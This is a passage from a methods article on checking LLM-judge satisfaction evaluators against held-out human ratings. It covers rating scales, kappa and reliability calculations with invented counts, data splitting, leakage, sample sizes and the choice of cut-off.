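# Checking an automatic satisfaction evaluator against held-out human ratings

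## Satisfaction ratings, automatic evaluators and the table that compares them

Developers of conversational assistants measure user satisfaction by having people rate what they received, usually from 1 (very dissatisfied) to 5 (very satisfied). These ratings are slow and costly to collect, and every new version of an assistant needs fresh ones. Many teams therefore use an automatic evaluator, a program that predicts the satisfaction score or label a person would have given. Most automatic evaluators today are LLM judges, which prompt a large language model to grade a reply or a conversation. Before relying on an evaluator, a team has to compare its output with reference ratings, which are human ratings that were not used to build or tune the evaluator. The comparison begins with a table of counts.

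### What a satisfaction rating records

A rating can cover a single reply, often called a turn, or a whole conversation. In *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) recruited 115 Chinese speakers to plan recipes, gifts, trips and courses of study with an assistant and afterwards score each of its replies. In *Simulating User Satisfaction for the Evaluation of Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2021) instead hired 40 annotators to read existing dialogues and judge how satisfied the user would be at each point in the conversation. Both teams used five-point scales but described the points differently.

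| Score | Users rating their own conversation (2026) | Annotators reading a transcript (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Very dissatisfied; no help | System fails to understand the request |
| 2 | Dissatisfied; not enough to make a decision | System understands the request but does nothing to satisfy it |
| 3 | Neutral; some ideas, too little detail | System satisfies part of the request, or explains how to get it fulfilled |
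| 4 | Satisfied; helpful but improvable | System satisfies the request, with surplus information or extra turns |
| 5 | Very satisfied; no obviously better reply | System satisfies the request completely and efficiently |

A correct answer that took an extra turn can earn a 5 on the first scale if the user sees no obvious way to improve it, but it cannot earn a 5 on the second. The middle point is especially hard to interpret because it means "neutral" to one group of raters and partial success to the other. *Domain-Independent turn-level Dialogue Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation* (Bodigutla et al., 2019) labels it "OK" on a scale from "Terrible" to "Excellent". Whether to count a 3 as satisfied is therefore a judgment that depends partly on the wording the raters saw.

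A rating of a whole conversation can differ from the average of its turn ratings. Sun and colleagues ran a pilot in which 12 experts each scored 20 dialogues, turn by turn and overall. The experts rated about 12% of the turns unsatisfying even though they were satisfied with the system overall. In *Joint Turn and Dialogue level User Satisfaction Estimation on Multi-Domain Conversations* (2020), Bodigutla and colleagues had annotators score the turns and users score the dialogues. The annotation workflow in *Toward More Accurate and Generalizable Evaluation Metrics for Task-Oriented Dialogs* (2023) also has separate questions for each response and for overall satisfaction. An evaluator's good agreement with human ratings of conversations is therefore weak evidence that it agrees with them on single replies, and vice versa.

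Satisfaction ratings also don't measure whether the assistant did its job. In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) had three annotators rate 150 conversations between customer-service agents and simulated customers on a 7-point scale, and separately checked whether each agent had completed the task. The agent had failed in 57.5% of the conversations rated 5 or higher, compared with 57.3% of the whole sample, so a high rating gave essentially no information about task success. The sample was small and stratified, and the raters were onlookers rather than customers, so the exact figure may not hold elsewhere. Still, comparing an evaluator with satisfaction ratings tests how well it predicts satisfaction, and a team that cares about task completion needs to measure that separately.

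### How an LLM judge produces a score

To get a score from an LLM judge, a program inserts the conversation into a fixed prompt template, sends it to a language model and extracts a number from the reply. *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs* (2025) includes a complete template for rating whole conversations. It consists of an instruction to evaluate user satisfaction impartially, descriptions of the five scale points, some factors to consider (relevance, grasp of the user's intent, likely success, efficiency, tone) and the transcript. The model must return a single integer.

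For single replies, Wang and colleagues used a generic judge prompt containing the task background, the conversation so far and the reply to score. Each score has a short description, and the descriptions put 3 on the dissatisfied side and 4 on the satisfied side. The model returns an integer score, a reason category and a one-sentence justification.

The evaluator's output has the same form as a human rating, so the two can be compared, but the same score may not mean the same thing. A model may almost never give a 1, or may give a 4 where most users would give a 5. Only a comparison with the reference ratings can show these differences.

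### Following the scale and matching the decision

The comparison tests whether the evaluator's scores rise and fall with the human ratings and land on or near the same points. It also tests whether the scores and ratings give the same labels once a cut-off divides the scale into dissatisfied and satisfied. At cut-off 3/4, which Wang and colleagues used, scores of 1 to 3 mean dissatisfied and scores of 4 and 5 mean satisfied.

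Which of these matters more depends on how the evaluator is used. A team comparing the average satisfaction of several assistants mainly needs scores that follow the scale. A team that wants a person to review every bad reply needs correct labels, and cares little whether a good reply scored 4 or 5. Some evaluators produce both outputs. For example, *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025), a study of coding agents, prompts its judge for a yes-or-no verdict on satisfaction and a score from 1 to 5.

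An evaluator can do comparatively well at matching ratings across the full scale but badly at detecting dissatisfied turns, or the reverse. Wang and colleagues tested a simple method that reuses the scores the same user gave to similar earlier turns. It scored 0.30 on a weighted kappa, which measures agreement across the full scale, and 0.24 on F1, which here measures how well a method detects dissatisfied turns. A perfect score on either measure is 1. A judge applying a checklist of signs of satisfaction and dissatisfaction scored 0.08 on kappa and 0.30 on F1. This reversal is partly because the checklist judge produced only labels, which the researchers converted to scores of 3 and 4. Neither method did well, but a team would choose a different one depending on which measure it used.

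The two questions also call for different statistics. In *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) recommend identifying the kind of judgment the evaluator produces before choosing a metric. For 1 to 5 scores, they prefer coefficients that account for the order of the scores, and for binary verdicts they list accuracy, F1 and Cohen's kappa.

### The table of 500 turns

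Suppose users have rated 500 replies from an assistant and an automatic evaluator has scored the same 500. The following table has a row for each human rating and a column for each evaluator score, and each cell counts the replies that received both. The counts are invented.

| Human rating | Evaluator 1 | Evaluator 2 | Evaluator 3 | Evaluator 4 | Evaluator 5 | Human total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
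| 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 20 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 14 | 24 | 8 | 50 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 17 | 90 | 60 | 170 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 70 | 170 | 250 |
| Evaluator total | 4 | 16 | 48 | 192 | 240 | 500 |

The 24 in the third row, for example, is the number of turns that users rated 3 and the evaluator scored 4. Each row shows how the evaluator scored turns that users gave the same rating. Its scores for the 20 turns that users rated 2 cover the whole scale, with 5 turns scored 2 and 8 scored 4 or 5. Each column shows how users rated the turns that received a given evaluator score, and so how reliable that score is. Of the 240 turns that the evaluator scored 5, users rated 170 a 5 and 10 a 3 or lower.

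The totals at the edges of the table show how often users and the evaluator gave each score. They are fairly close for scores of 5 (250 from users and 240 from the evaluator), but the evaluator gave only 4 scores of 1, compared with 10 from users. Similar totals do not establish agreement on individual turns, since the evaluator could give each score as often as users do but to different turns.

Most of the ratings in the invented table are high, as they were in the data of Wang and colleagues. Their average score was 4.23, and 1,261 of the 8,060 rated turns, or about 16%, scored 3 or lower. The share in the invented table is also 16%, or 80 of 500 turns. This share of dissatisfied reference ratings is the base rate.

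### From raw agreement to Cohen's kappa

The simplest summary is raw agreement, the share of turns on which the two scores are identical. These turns lie on the diagonal from top left to bottom right, and they total 3 + 5 + 14 + 90 + 170 = 282, or 56.4% of the 500 turns. The scores differ by exactly one point on another 185 turns, so they agree within one point on 467 turns, or 93.4%.

The second figure is high largely because of how the human ratings are distributed. A program that scored every turn 4 without reading it would be within one point of the human rating on 470 turns, or 94%, slightly more than the evaluator.

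Cohen's kappa, which dates from a 1960 paper by the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects exact agreement for this kind of luck. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement to expect if the two raters kept their own frequencies for each score but assigned the scores independently of each other:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa divides the agreement achieved beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at the level of chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

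To find chance agreement, take each score in turn and multiply the human share by the evaluator's share. Users gave a 5 to 250 of the 500 turns (0.50) and the evaluator did so for 240 (0.48), so under independence both would give a 5 on 0.50 × 0.48 = 0.24 of the turns. The five products are:

| Score | Human share | Evaluator share | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.008 | 0.00016 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.032 | 0.00128 |
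| 3 | 0.10 | 0.096 | 0.00960 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.384 | 0.13056 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.480 | 0.24000 |

They add up to a chance agreement of 0.3816, nearly all of it from fours and fives. Kappa is then (0.564 − 0.3816) / (1 − 0.3816) = 0.1824 / 0.6184, or 0.295, which means the evaluator's agreement with the human ratings is about 30% of the way from chance to perfect.

That is much lower than 93.4%, but it is arguably too harsh. This version of kappa treats every mismatch alike, so a 5 in place of a 4 counts as much as a 5 in place of a 1. In the invented table, 130 of the 218 mismatches are swaps between 4 and 5. Weighted kappa, which penalises larger gaps more heavily, and correlation coefficients suit the full scale better because they use the order of the scores.

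### Folding the table into four cells

We can compare decisions instead of scores by applying the cut-off to both the human and the automatic ratings. At cut-off 3/4, the first three rows merge into "dissatisfied" and the last two into "satisfied". The columns merge in the same way, which reduces the table from 25 cells to four.

| Human label | Evaluator: dissatisfied | Evaluator: satisfied | Total |
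|---|---|---|---|
| Dissatisfied | 38 (caught) | 42 (missed) | 80 |
| Satisfied | 30 (false alarms) | 390 (correctly passed) | 420 |
| Total | 68 | 432 | 500 |

All 130 turns where one rating was 4 and the other was 5 now count among the 390, because that difference does not affect the label. The 24 turns that the human rated 3 and the evaluator rated 4 also differed by only one point, but they now count among the 42 misses.

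Raw agreement on the labels is (38 + 390) / 500, or 85.6%, which again makes the evaluator look better than it is. A program that labelled every turn satisfied would agree with the users on 420 turns, or 84%, but it would never catch a dissatisfied one and its kappa would be zero. The evaluator does better than that, but it still misses 42 of the 80 turns that left users dissatisfied, which matters far more than raw agreement if its job is to find bad replies.

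### Why each task needs its own check

Good agreement with human ratings on one task is a poor guide to agreement on another. The broadest evidence comes from *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2025), which compared 11 language models with human judgments on 20 datasets. For categorical answers, GPT-4o's agreement with humans, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.84 on a dataset about following instructions, 0.58 on an adversarial version of it, and −0.24 on one of the safety datasets. For graded scores, its rank correlation with human judgments varied widely even within dialogue, with 0.69 on the DailyDialog dataset and 0.26 on Topical Chat.

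Harder tasks explain only part of this. Bavaresco and colleagues estimated a ceiling for many of the datasets by measuring how well individual raters matched the pooled human judgment. On Topical Chat that ceiling was 0.56, lower than DailyDialog's 0.79 but more than twice GPT-4o's score. They concluded that anyone using an LLM judge should first validate it against human judgments of the task at hand.

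Their models date from 2024. Newer ones are better judges, but their accuracy still depends on the task. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested ten recent models in 120 combinations of model, prompt and rating scale. Average scores were mostly close to the human ones, but errors on individual sentences varied by task. The average error exceeded half a point on a 7-point scale in 3% of the combinations for sentiment and 83% for toxicity, on which the human raters also agreed less. No model was consistently best, and one ranked first in some toxicity set-ups and ninth in others.

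Results for satisfaction itself vary just as much. In the customer-service study by Bodhwani and colleagues, two LLM judges had rank correlations of 0.85 and 0.83 with the annotators' satisfaction ratings, about as high as the annotators' agreement with one another. Wang and colleagues found rank correlations of only 0.11 to 0.16 for generic judges predicting how users had rated their own conversations, though with a small model. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026), 21 people used a research assistant that tailors its reports to each user. LLM judges predicting their satisfaction never did better than always giving the most common answer. Some of the gap between studies probably comes from who gave the ratings. An outside annotator has to rely on the transcript, which the judge can also read, but a user's own rating also reflects needs and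 tastes that may never appear in it.

Many researchers skip the check. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, surveyed text generation papers from four conferences. In 2025, 46% of the papers used an LLM judge, but only 16% explicitly compared one with human evaluation.

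## Collecting human ratings and holding some back

The 500 human ratings in the invented table came from users. If annotators had read and rated the same conversations afterwards instead, the evaluator's scores would have been the same, but their agreement with the human ratings would probably have changed. A team therefore has to decide whose ratings to collect before it can interpret any comparison with them. It then has to decide how many ratings it needs and which ones its developers may see.

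### The user's own rating or an onlooker's

A user's own rating is the natural reference, since the evaluator is supposed to predict the user's satisfaction, but it is hard to get. *Multi-domain Conversation Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation* (Bodigutla, Polymenakos and Matsoukas, 2019) describes asking for feedback during a conversation as intrusive, and the feedback as sparse. Annotators, by contrast, can rate any stored conversation, and several can rate the same turn.

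To see how well annotators stand in for users, Bodigutla and colleagues gave eight users of Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, 30 set goals and had them rate its responses from 1 to 5. Three annotators then listened to the recordings and rated 950 turns, with access to the whole conversation, including how the user reacted next. Their average rating correlated at 0.76 with the users' ratings. For three other annotators, who rated 700 turns under an older scheme that asks for a running judgment of the conversation so far, the correlation was only 0.32. (Another write-up of the study, *Domain-Independent turn-level Dialogue Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation*, gives 0.36.) So the instructions mattered at least as much as using annotators did.

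The three annotators who did well correlated at 0.94 with one another but only 0.76 with the users, so random error by the annotators explains very little of their disagreement with the users. Either the users rated somewhat erratically, or the annotators shared an idea of a good response that the users did not hold. The study doesn't show which. The correlation with users may also be lower for other assistants, because personal taste matters less when pursuing a set goal on a voice assistant than when choosing a present.

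Outside annotators seem to do worse when they are judging only a feeling. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared the emotions people reported in their own posts with labels from outside human annotators and language models. Cohen's kappa ranged from 0 to 0.45, and the models did better than the annotators on most emotions.

*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared satisfaction ratings from inside and outside a conversation, but its user was simulated by a language model playing a persona. The simulated user asked a web-browsing agent to carry out a task, answered the agent's questions and then rated its own satisfaction from 1 to 5. A separate instance of the same model rated the result from outside, as did two human annotators, who rated 990 results each. The annotators agreed more closely with the outside model (weighted kappas of 0.52 and 0.60) than with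 the simulated user (0.37 and 0.44).

Yet the persona agent's ratings separated success from failure better than the outside judge's did. On tasks that required an action on a website, a successful run had roughly a 62% chance of scoring higher than a failed one with the persona agent, compared with 56% with the outside judge. The persona agent rated runs against all the requirements in its instructions, including ones it never stated, which may explain the difference.

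Simulated users are weak evidence about real ones, but the result fits a difference across earlier studies, where LLM judges matched annotators' satisfaction ratings much better than users' own. A team that has only annotators' ratings has tested whether the evaluator can replace annotators, and needs at least a modest set of users' own ratings on the same kind of conversation to learn whether it predicts users' ratings.

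Ratings also depend on when users are asked. A user who rates a travel booking as soon as the assistant reports success is judging that report rather than the booking itself. When the persona agent learned what had actually changed on the website, its average rating of failed action tasks fell from 3.55 to 2.39.

### How reliability limits agreement

Reliability is how far the human ratings would repeat if the team collected them again. It runs from 0 to 1, and one can think of it as the correlation between two independent rounds of rating the same turns. The evaluator's scores have a reliability as well, since a language model can give different scores to the same reply on different runs. Random error on either side lowers the correlation between them, an effect that the psychologist Charles Spearman described in 1904:

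observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the human ratings × reliability of the evaluator's scores)

The true correlation is the correlation between the evaluator's scores and the human ratings if neither contained random error. Suppose it is 0.80, the human ratings have a reliability of 0.50 and the evaluator's scores have a reliability of 0.95. The square root of 0.50 × 0.95 is 0.69, so the team would observe a correlation of 0.80 × 0.69, or 0.55. A team that had hoped for 0.70 might discard this evaluator even though most of the shortfall comes from the ratings.

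The formula also caps the correlation with these human ratings at √0.50, or 0.71, even for an evaluator that has no random error and predicts the true ratings perfectly. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) uses the same square root to calculate the highest correlation any model could achieve with its human data.

A reliability of 0.50 is not unusually low for one person's rating. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), single human ratings on three criteria had reliabilities between 0.49 and 0.55.

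It is safer to report the observed correlation first, followed by the value of 0.80 corrected for reliability. The corrected value carries over any error in the reliability estimates, and it describes an ideal comparison that nobody carried out. Reliability also accounts only for random error. If every annotator rates long replies too generously, their ratings will be highly repeatable but will still misrepresent what users think.

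### What several raters add

Averaging the ratings of several people cancels some of their random error. If one rater has reliability r, the average of k similar raters has a reliability of kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), known as the Spearman–Brown formula. For the evaluator in the example, this gives:

| Raters averaged per turn | Reliability of the average | Correlation the team would observe | Ceiling for a perfect evaluator |
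|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.95 |

Most of the gain comes from the second and third raters. With a fixed budget, a team considering more than three ratings per turn would often do better to rate more turns instead. In an extreme case from speech scoring, described in *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), one rater's fluency scores had a reliability of 0.371, and averaging 80 raters' scores raised it to 0.979, as the formula predicts.

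Comparing an evaluator's agreement with averaged human ratings to two raters' agreement with each other is common but misleading. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a paper on emotional support, two experts agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.40 on the hardest of three qualities, while two LLM judges agreed with the experts' average at 0.63 and 0.65. The paper warns against concluding that the judges outperformed the experts, because an average is an easier target than a single noisy rater. The fair human benchmark is one person's agreement with the average of the others. In the speech data, a single rater correlated at 0.62 with the 80-rater consensus, far below the theoretical maximum of 0.99.

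Even without averaging the human ratings, an evaluator can agree with individual raters more than they agree with each other. Matching human agreement is therefore a low bar when the raters barely agree. In the worked example, two individual raters would correlate at 0.50 with each other, but the evaluator would correlate at 0.55 with either of them because it is more consistent. Something similar may have happened in *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), where annotators guessed which of two systems a simulated user would find more satisfying. They agreed with each other on 47.4% of the pairs (a kappa of 0.19) and with two LLM judges on 59.0% (0.34).

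None of this helps much with users' own ratings, because only one person had the conversation and nobody else's rating can be averaged with theirs. A second person reading the transcript can only estimate how satisfied that user was. The team can ask the user to rate some turns again a few days later, but the user may remember the earlier answers, which would make the ratings look more reliable than they are.

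If the errors on the two sides are independent, the observed correlation cannot exceed the square root of the users' reliability, so squaring the correlation gives a rough lower limit on that reliability. The 0.76 from Bodigutla and colleagues would then imply a reliability of at least 0.76², or about 0.58, for those users. This estimate is only tentative because it comes from eight users, and users choosing presents might well be less consistent.

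### Disagreement that a single label hides

Annotation teams usually reduce several ratings of a turn to one, by majority vote or averaging. If two people rate a reply 5 and a third thinks it is terrible and rates it 1, the average is 3.67. Ratings of 4, 4 and 3 have the same average, though everyone found the reply middling to good. A team that stores only the average can't tell these cases apart later.

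Evaluators do worse on items that people disagree about. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled every turn, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the items. An LLM judge's agreement with the winning score was 0.63 on those items and 0.34 on items where only two people had chosen that score. With binary labels, the figures were 0.93 and 0.76. A team that dropped the contested turns without saying so would therefore make its evaluator look much better than it is.

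Keeping all the ratings preserves disagreement between people, but not each person's doubts. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) study cases where a rater considers more than one answer reasonable but has to pick one. Suppose six of ten annotators mark a reply satisfied and four mark it dissatisfied. Six may have been sure of one answer and four of the other, or all ten may have thought either answer defensible and more of them happened to choose satisfied. The ten labels are identical in both cases, and Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices cannot in general distinguish the two.

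When more than one answer may be reasonable, raters can select every answer they consider reasonable, and judges can be compared with those sets. An alternative is to add a "maybe" option and tell raters to use it whenever both answers fit. Using the full sets can change how the judges rank. On a toxicity task where raters had to pick one answer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 agreed with them best and Mistral Small ranked second worst, but Claude performed 30% worse than Mistral Small when the comparison used the full sets.

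How much of this applies to satisfaction depends on who is rating. An annotator who wonders whether a half-useful recipe counts as a 3 or a 4 faces the problem Guerdan and colleagues describe. A user presumably knows how they feel, but may still hesitate over which number expresses it. If the budget allows, it seems worth letting annotators mark two adjacent scores, at least on a sample, and keeping every individual rating in the file.

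### Tuning ratings and held-out ratings

After collecting the ratings, the team divides them into a tuning set and a held-out set. The evaluator's developers use the tuning set to improve it. They can read the ratings in this set, test prompts on them, and use them to adjust the scores or the cut-off. The team keeps the held-out set for the final check. Machine-learning researchers have long split their data this way, but Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, notes that tools built around LLM judges seldom keep the two sets apart.

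Ratings should be split by user or by conversation, never by single turn, because turns in one conversation share a topic, constraints and a user with particular rating habits. Suppose a team randomly assigns 80% of its turns to tuning. For a held-out turn from a five-turn conversation, the chance that the other four turns are also held out is 0.2⁴, or about 0.2%. Nearly every held-out turn from such conversations would therefore have at least one turn from the same conversation in the tuning set, and the evaluator could score well by having learned that the user rates generously.

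The unit to hold out depends on what will be new when the evaluator is deployed. If it will score conversations with new users, the team should hold out whole users. If it will score new conversations with the same users, holding out conversations is enough. If the assistant is about to gain a new feature, the team should keep all conversations about one existing feature out of tuning. Bodigutla and colleagues did this with one Alexa application. On the full rating scale, their best model's predictions correlated with annotators' ratings at about 0.79 for familiar kinds of request and 0.67 for the new application. The model was no worse at detecting dissatisfied turns in the new application.

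Splitting the file correctly is not enough, because information from held-out ratings can reach the evaluator in several ways:

- A developer reads the evaluator's mistakes on the held-out set, rewrites the prompt to fix them and measures again on the same turns.
- The prompt contains a few rated examples to show the model how to score, and some of them come from held-out conversations.
- The team calibrates the evaluator, shifting or stretching its scores to match human use of the scale, with the held-out ratings as the target.
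- The team tries several cut-offs on the held-out set and reports the one that works best.
- The team compares many models or prompts on the held-out set and reports the winner's score as its expected performance.

The last two bias the result even when nobody reads the conversations. Suppose 20 versions of a prompt all have a true false-satisfied rate of 50%, meaning that each labels half of the dissatisfied turns as satisfied. Measured on 80 dissatisfied turns, each version's rate has a standard error of about 5.6 points. The lowest of 20 independent measurements would be about 10 points too low on average. Versions tested on the same turns share many of their mistakes, so the real bias is smaller, but it consistently favours the evaluator. The remedy is to make these choices on the tuning set and run the chosen evaluator on the held-out set once. If the result is disappointing and development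 resumes, the old held-out ratings become tuning data and the next check needs new ratings.

### A worked design: 115 users and four kinds of task

Wang and colleagues, whose five scale points appear in the previous section, took their reference ratings from the users themselves. The 115 participants, who skewed towards students, had all used LLM assistants before. Each filled in a profile of their tastes and habits and could then complete up to 19 tasks. The researchers told them to follow their own real needs and ask about details they cared about, so that the final plan would be usable. This makes the ratings more personal than ratings of tasks with set goals, and probably harder for an onlooker to predict.

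Participants rated the replies in a questionnaire after each conversation ended. When they gave a reply 3 or lower, they also chose a main reason, such as too little detail or an unmet requirement. The 1,833 conversations yielded the 8,060 rated turns, of which 6,799 were rated satisfactory and 1,261 unsatisfactory. Rating afterwards avoids interrupting the conversation, but hindsight can affect the ratings. A vague second reply may look worse, or more forgivable, once the user has seen the fifth. An evaluator given only the conversation up to the reply doesn't have that later context.

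The researchers wanted to know whether an evaluator could use what it had learned about a person, so they gave it some of that person's ratings. They held back the ratings for each of the four kinds of task in turn. For instance, when scoring a user's gift conversations, the evaluator can use that user's ratings of conversations about recipes, travel and learning a skill, but not their ratings of gift conversations. The main comparison covers 6,474 turns from 90 users.

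This prevents the evaluator from copying the rating of a neighbouring turn, while still letting it learn that a user is strict or likes tables. The result therefore applies to known users with a new kind of task. It doesn't directly show how the memory-based evaluator would do with a user who has rated nothing. The researchers split the data by user for their trained baseline models, which learn from labelled examples.

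The design has two smaller limitations. First, calibration uses the evaluator's raw scores for all of a user's turns in the task being tested. This leaks no human ratings, but an evaluator scoring a live conversation would not yet have all of those scores. Second, the researchers chose the calibration method for the main comparison by trying two methods on a 20-user test subset and keeping the one that better detected dissatisfied turns. If those 20 users were also among the 90, as seems likely, they made this choice using test ratings. The two methods scored within about 0.015 of each other on every agreement measure, so any benefit to the reported result was probably tiny.

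### How many ratings the check needs

The total number of ratings matters less than the number of dissatisfied ones. The false-satisfied rate, which is the figure of most interest to a team looking for bad replies, depends only on turns that left the user dissatisfied. For a 95% interval, the number of such turns needed is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / margin²

where p is the expected rate and the margin is the distance from the estimate to either end of the interval. For a rate near 50% and a margin of 10 percentage points, this gives 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 96 dissatisfied turns. At a base rate of 16%, a team has to collect about 96 / 0.16 = 600 randomly chosen ratings to find them.

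The invented table has slightly too few dissatisfied turns for a 10-point margin. The evaluator missed 42 of 80, a false-satisfied rate of 52.5% with a margin of about 11 points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 63%. Narrowing the margin from 10 points to 5 takes four times as many dissatisfied turns, which means about 2,400 ratings at this base rate. The false-dissatisfied rate is much easier to estimate precisely because satisfied turns are plentiful. In the table it is 30 out of 420, or 7%, with a margin of about 2.5 points.

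As assistants improve, dissatisfied turns become rarer, so finding enough of them takes more ratings. When Wang and colleagues used their evaluator to score replies from newer models, it predicted that 4.7% of those from Claude Opus 4.7 would leave users dissatisfied. If the actual rate is the same, a team would need about 2,000 random ratings to find 96 dissatisfied turns.

These calculations treat every rating as independent, but ratings from one user tend to resemble each other, so the real margins are wider. Participants in the study by Wang and colleagues rated about 70 turns each. At that rate, nine people could supply 600 ratings and meet the target, but their ratings would be very weak evidence about other users.

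### Oversampling turns that probably disappointed

A team that cannot collect 2,000 ratings can sample more heavily where dissatisfied turns are more common. The simplest method is to run the evaluator first and send human raters a larger share of the turns it labels dissatisfied than of the other turns.

In a pool of 10,000 turns with the same proportions as the invented table, the evaluator labels 1,360 dissatisfied and 8,640 satisfied. The team draws 136 turns at random from those labeled dissatisfied and 144 from those labeled satisfied. On average, people will rate 76 of the 136 and 14 of the 144 as dissatisfied. That makes 90 dissatisfied turns from 280 ratings, about twice as many as a random sample of 280 from the whole pool would contain.

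The raw counts now greatly understate the false-satisfied rate. The evaluator missed 14 of the 90, which suggests a rate of 16%, but the true rate in the pool is 52.5%. The sample contains far too many of the cases the evaluator caught because its output was used to select them. To correct this, the team weights each turn by the number of turns in the pool that it represents, which is 10 for each of the 136 and 60 for each of the 144. The weighted counts are 76 × 10 = 760 caught and 14 × 60 = 840 missed. This gives a rate of 840 out of 1,600, or 52.5%, which matches the true rate.

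Weighting removes the bias, but the estimate of missed turns is still uncertain because it rests on 14 cases that each count 60 times. Its margin of error is about 13 points, compared with about 15 for a random sample of 280 turns and about 10 for a random sample of 90 dissatisfied turns. Oversampling by the evaluator's own labels therefore narrows the margin only slightly here, because the false-satisfied rate depends most on turns the evaluator did not flag.

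A signal that does not depend on the evaluator should work better. Two candidates are whether the user rephrased the request and whether the system's response contained an apology, both of which Bodigutla and colleagues used as inputs to their satisfaction models. Whatever the signal, the team has to record each turn's chance of selection when it draws the sample. It must also include some turns without the signal, because weighting cannot make up for a part of the pool that was never sampled.

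Reweighting a sample to match the full collection can reverse a comparison. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), two researchers checked a language model's labels for whether users had completed their tasks. Because the model rarely labelled a task as not completed, they sampled 100 conversations from each of its three labels. One researcher agreed with the model on 52% of the sample and the other on 39%. Reweighting the sample to match the mix of labels in the full collection raised estimated agreement to 72% for the first researcher and 81% for the second.

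Oversampling suits annotators better than users, since annotators can rate a stored conversation at any time. To oversample users' own ratings, the assistant has to detect the signal during or just after the conversation and ask for a rating then. If only some users answer, the recorded chance of being asked no longer equals the chance of ending up in the sample, and the weights will be off by an unknown amount.

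## Choosing where satisfied begins on a 1 to 5 scale

The number of dissatisfied turns a team has collected depends on where it sets the cut-off. At cut-off 3/4, where a 3 counts as dissatisfied, the invented table contains 80. If a 3 counts as satisfied, it contains only 30, and the base rate falls from 16% to 6%. A team that wants 96 dissatisfied turns then needs about 1,600 random ratings instead of 600. Almost everyone agrees about the ends of the scale, so the choice is usually about how to classify a 3. Researchers have variously counted it as satisfied, counted it as dissatisfied, given it its own class, or left it out.

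### Conventions in use

Bodigutla and colleagues counted ratings of 3 and above as satisfactory. They wanted to find problematic turns and thought that separating the 1s and 2s from the higher ratings was enough. Sun and colleagues used the same boundary and described the five points in almost the same words.

Wang and colleagues put the boundary one point higher, at 4. Many customer surveys do the same when they report a "top two box" score, the share of respondents who chose one of the two highest options. A survey team reporting this share can leave open whether everyone else was dissatisfied or merely indifferent, but Wang and colleagues have to decide. They call scores of 1 to 3 "dissatisfied" when testing their evaluator but "dissatisfied-or-neutral" when describing their data.

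Other researchers keep the midpoint separate. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *User Satisfaction Estimation with Sequential Dialogue Act Modeling in Goal-oriented Conversational Systems*, reused the ratings from Sun and colleagues. They labelled a turn dissatisfied if its average rating was below 3, neutral if it was exactly 3 and satisfied if it was above 3. They reasoned that the line between "satisfied" and "very satisfied" is often blurred, and that real applications mostly need to know which way the user leaned. Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval*, adopted the same rule.

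In *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models*, Lin, Neville and colleagues (2024) did not have to choose a cutoff for their main dataset because they used thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot. They also tested their method on the dialogues from Sun and colleagues, combining the turn labels (satisfied, neutral or dissatisfied) into one label per conversation. They do not explain how they got those three labels from the 1 to 5 ratings.

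Their rule labels a conversation neutral only if it has no satisfied or dissatisfied turns. If a conversation has both kinds, the researchers give it the label that came first and discard everything from the first conflicting turn onward. A conversation that starts well and ends badly therefore enters the data as a short, satisfied one. The rule also leaves few neutral conversations. On MultiWOZ, a collection of dialogues about bookings and travel information, it produced 560 satisfied conversations, 524 dissatisfied and 71 neutral.

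### What one point does to a dataset

Sun and colleagues published the number of ratings at each point of the scale for five collections of dialogues. Most of the ratings are 3s, so moving the start of "satisfied" from 3 to 4 reclassifies most of them as unsatisfied.

| Collection | Ratings | Share rated 3 | Satisfied at cut-off 2/3 | Satisfied at cut-off 3/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiWOZ (bookings and travel) | 12,553 | 88.8% | 94.1% | 5.4% |
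| SGD (virtual assistant, many services) | 13,833 | 83.2% | 94.4% | 11.2% |
| JDDC (Chinese online-shop support) | 54,517 | 82.6% | 90.9% | 8.4% |
| ReDial (film recommendations) | 11,887 | 81.0% | 93.8% | 12.8% |
| CCPE (talk about film tastes) | 6,860 | 77.5% | 78.4% | 0.9% |

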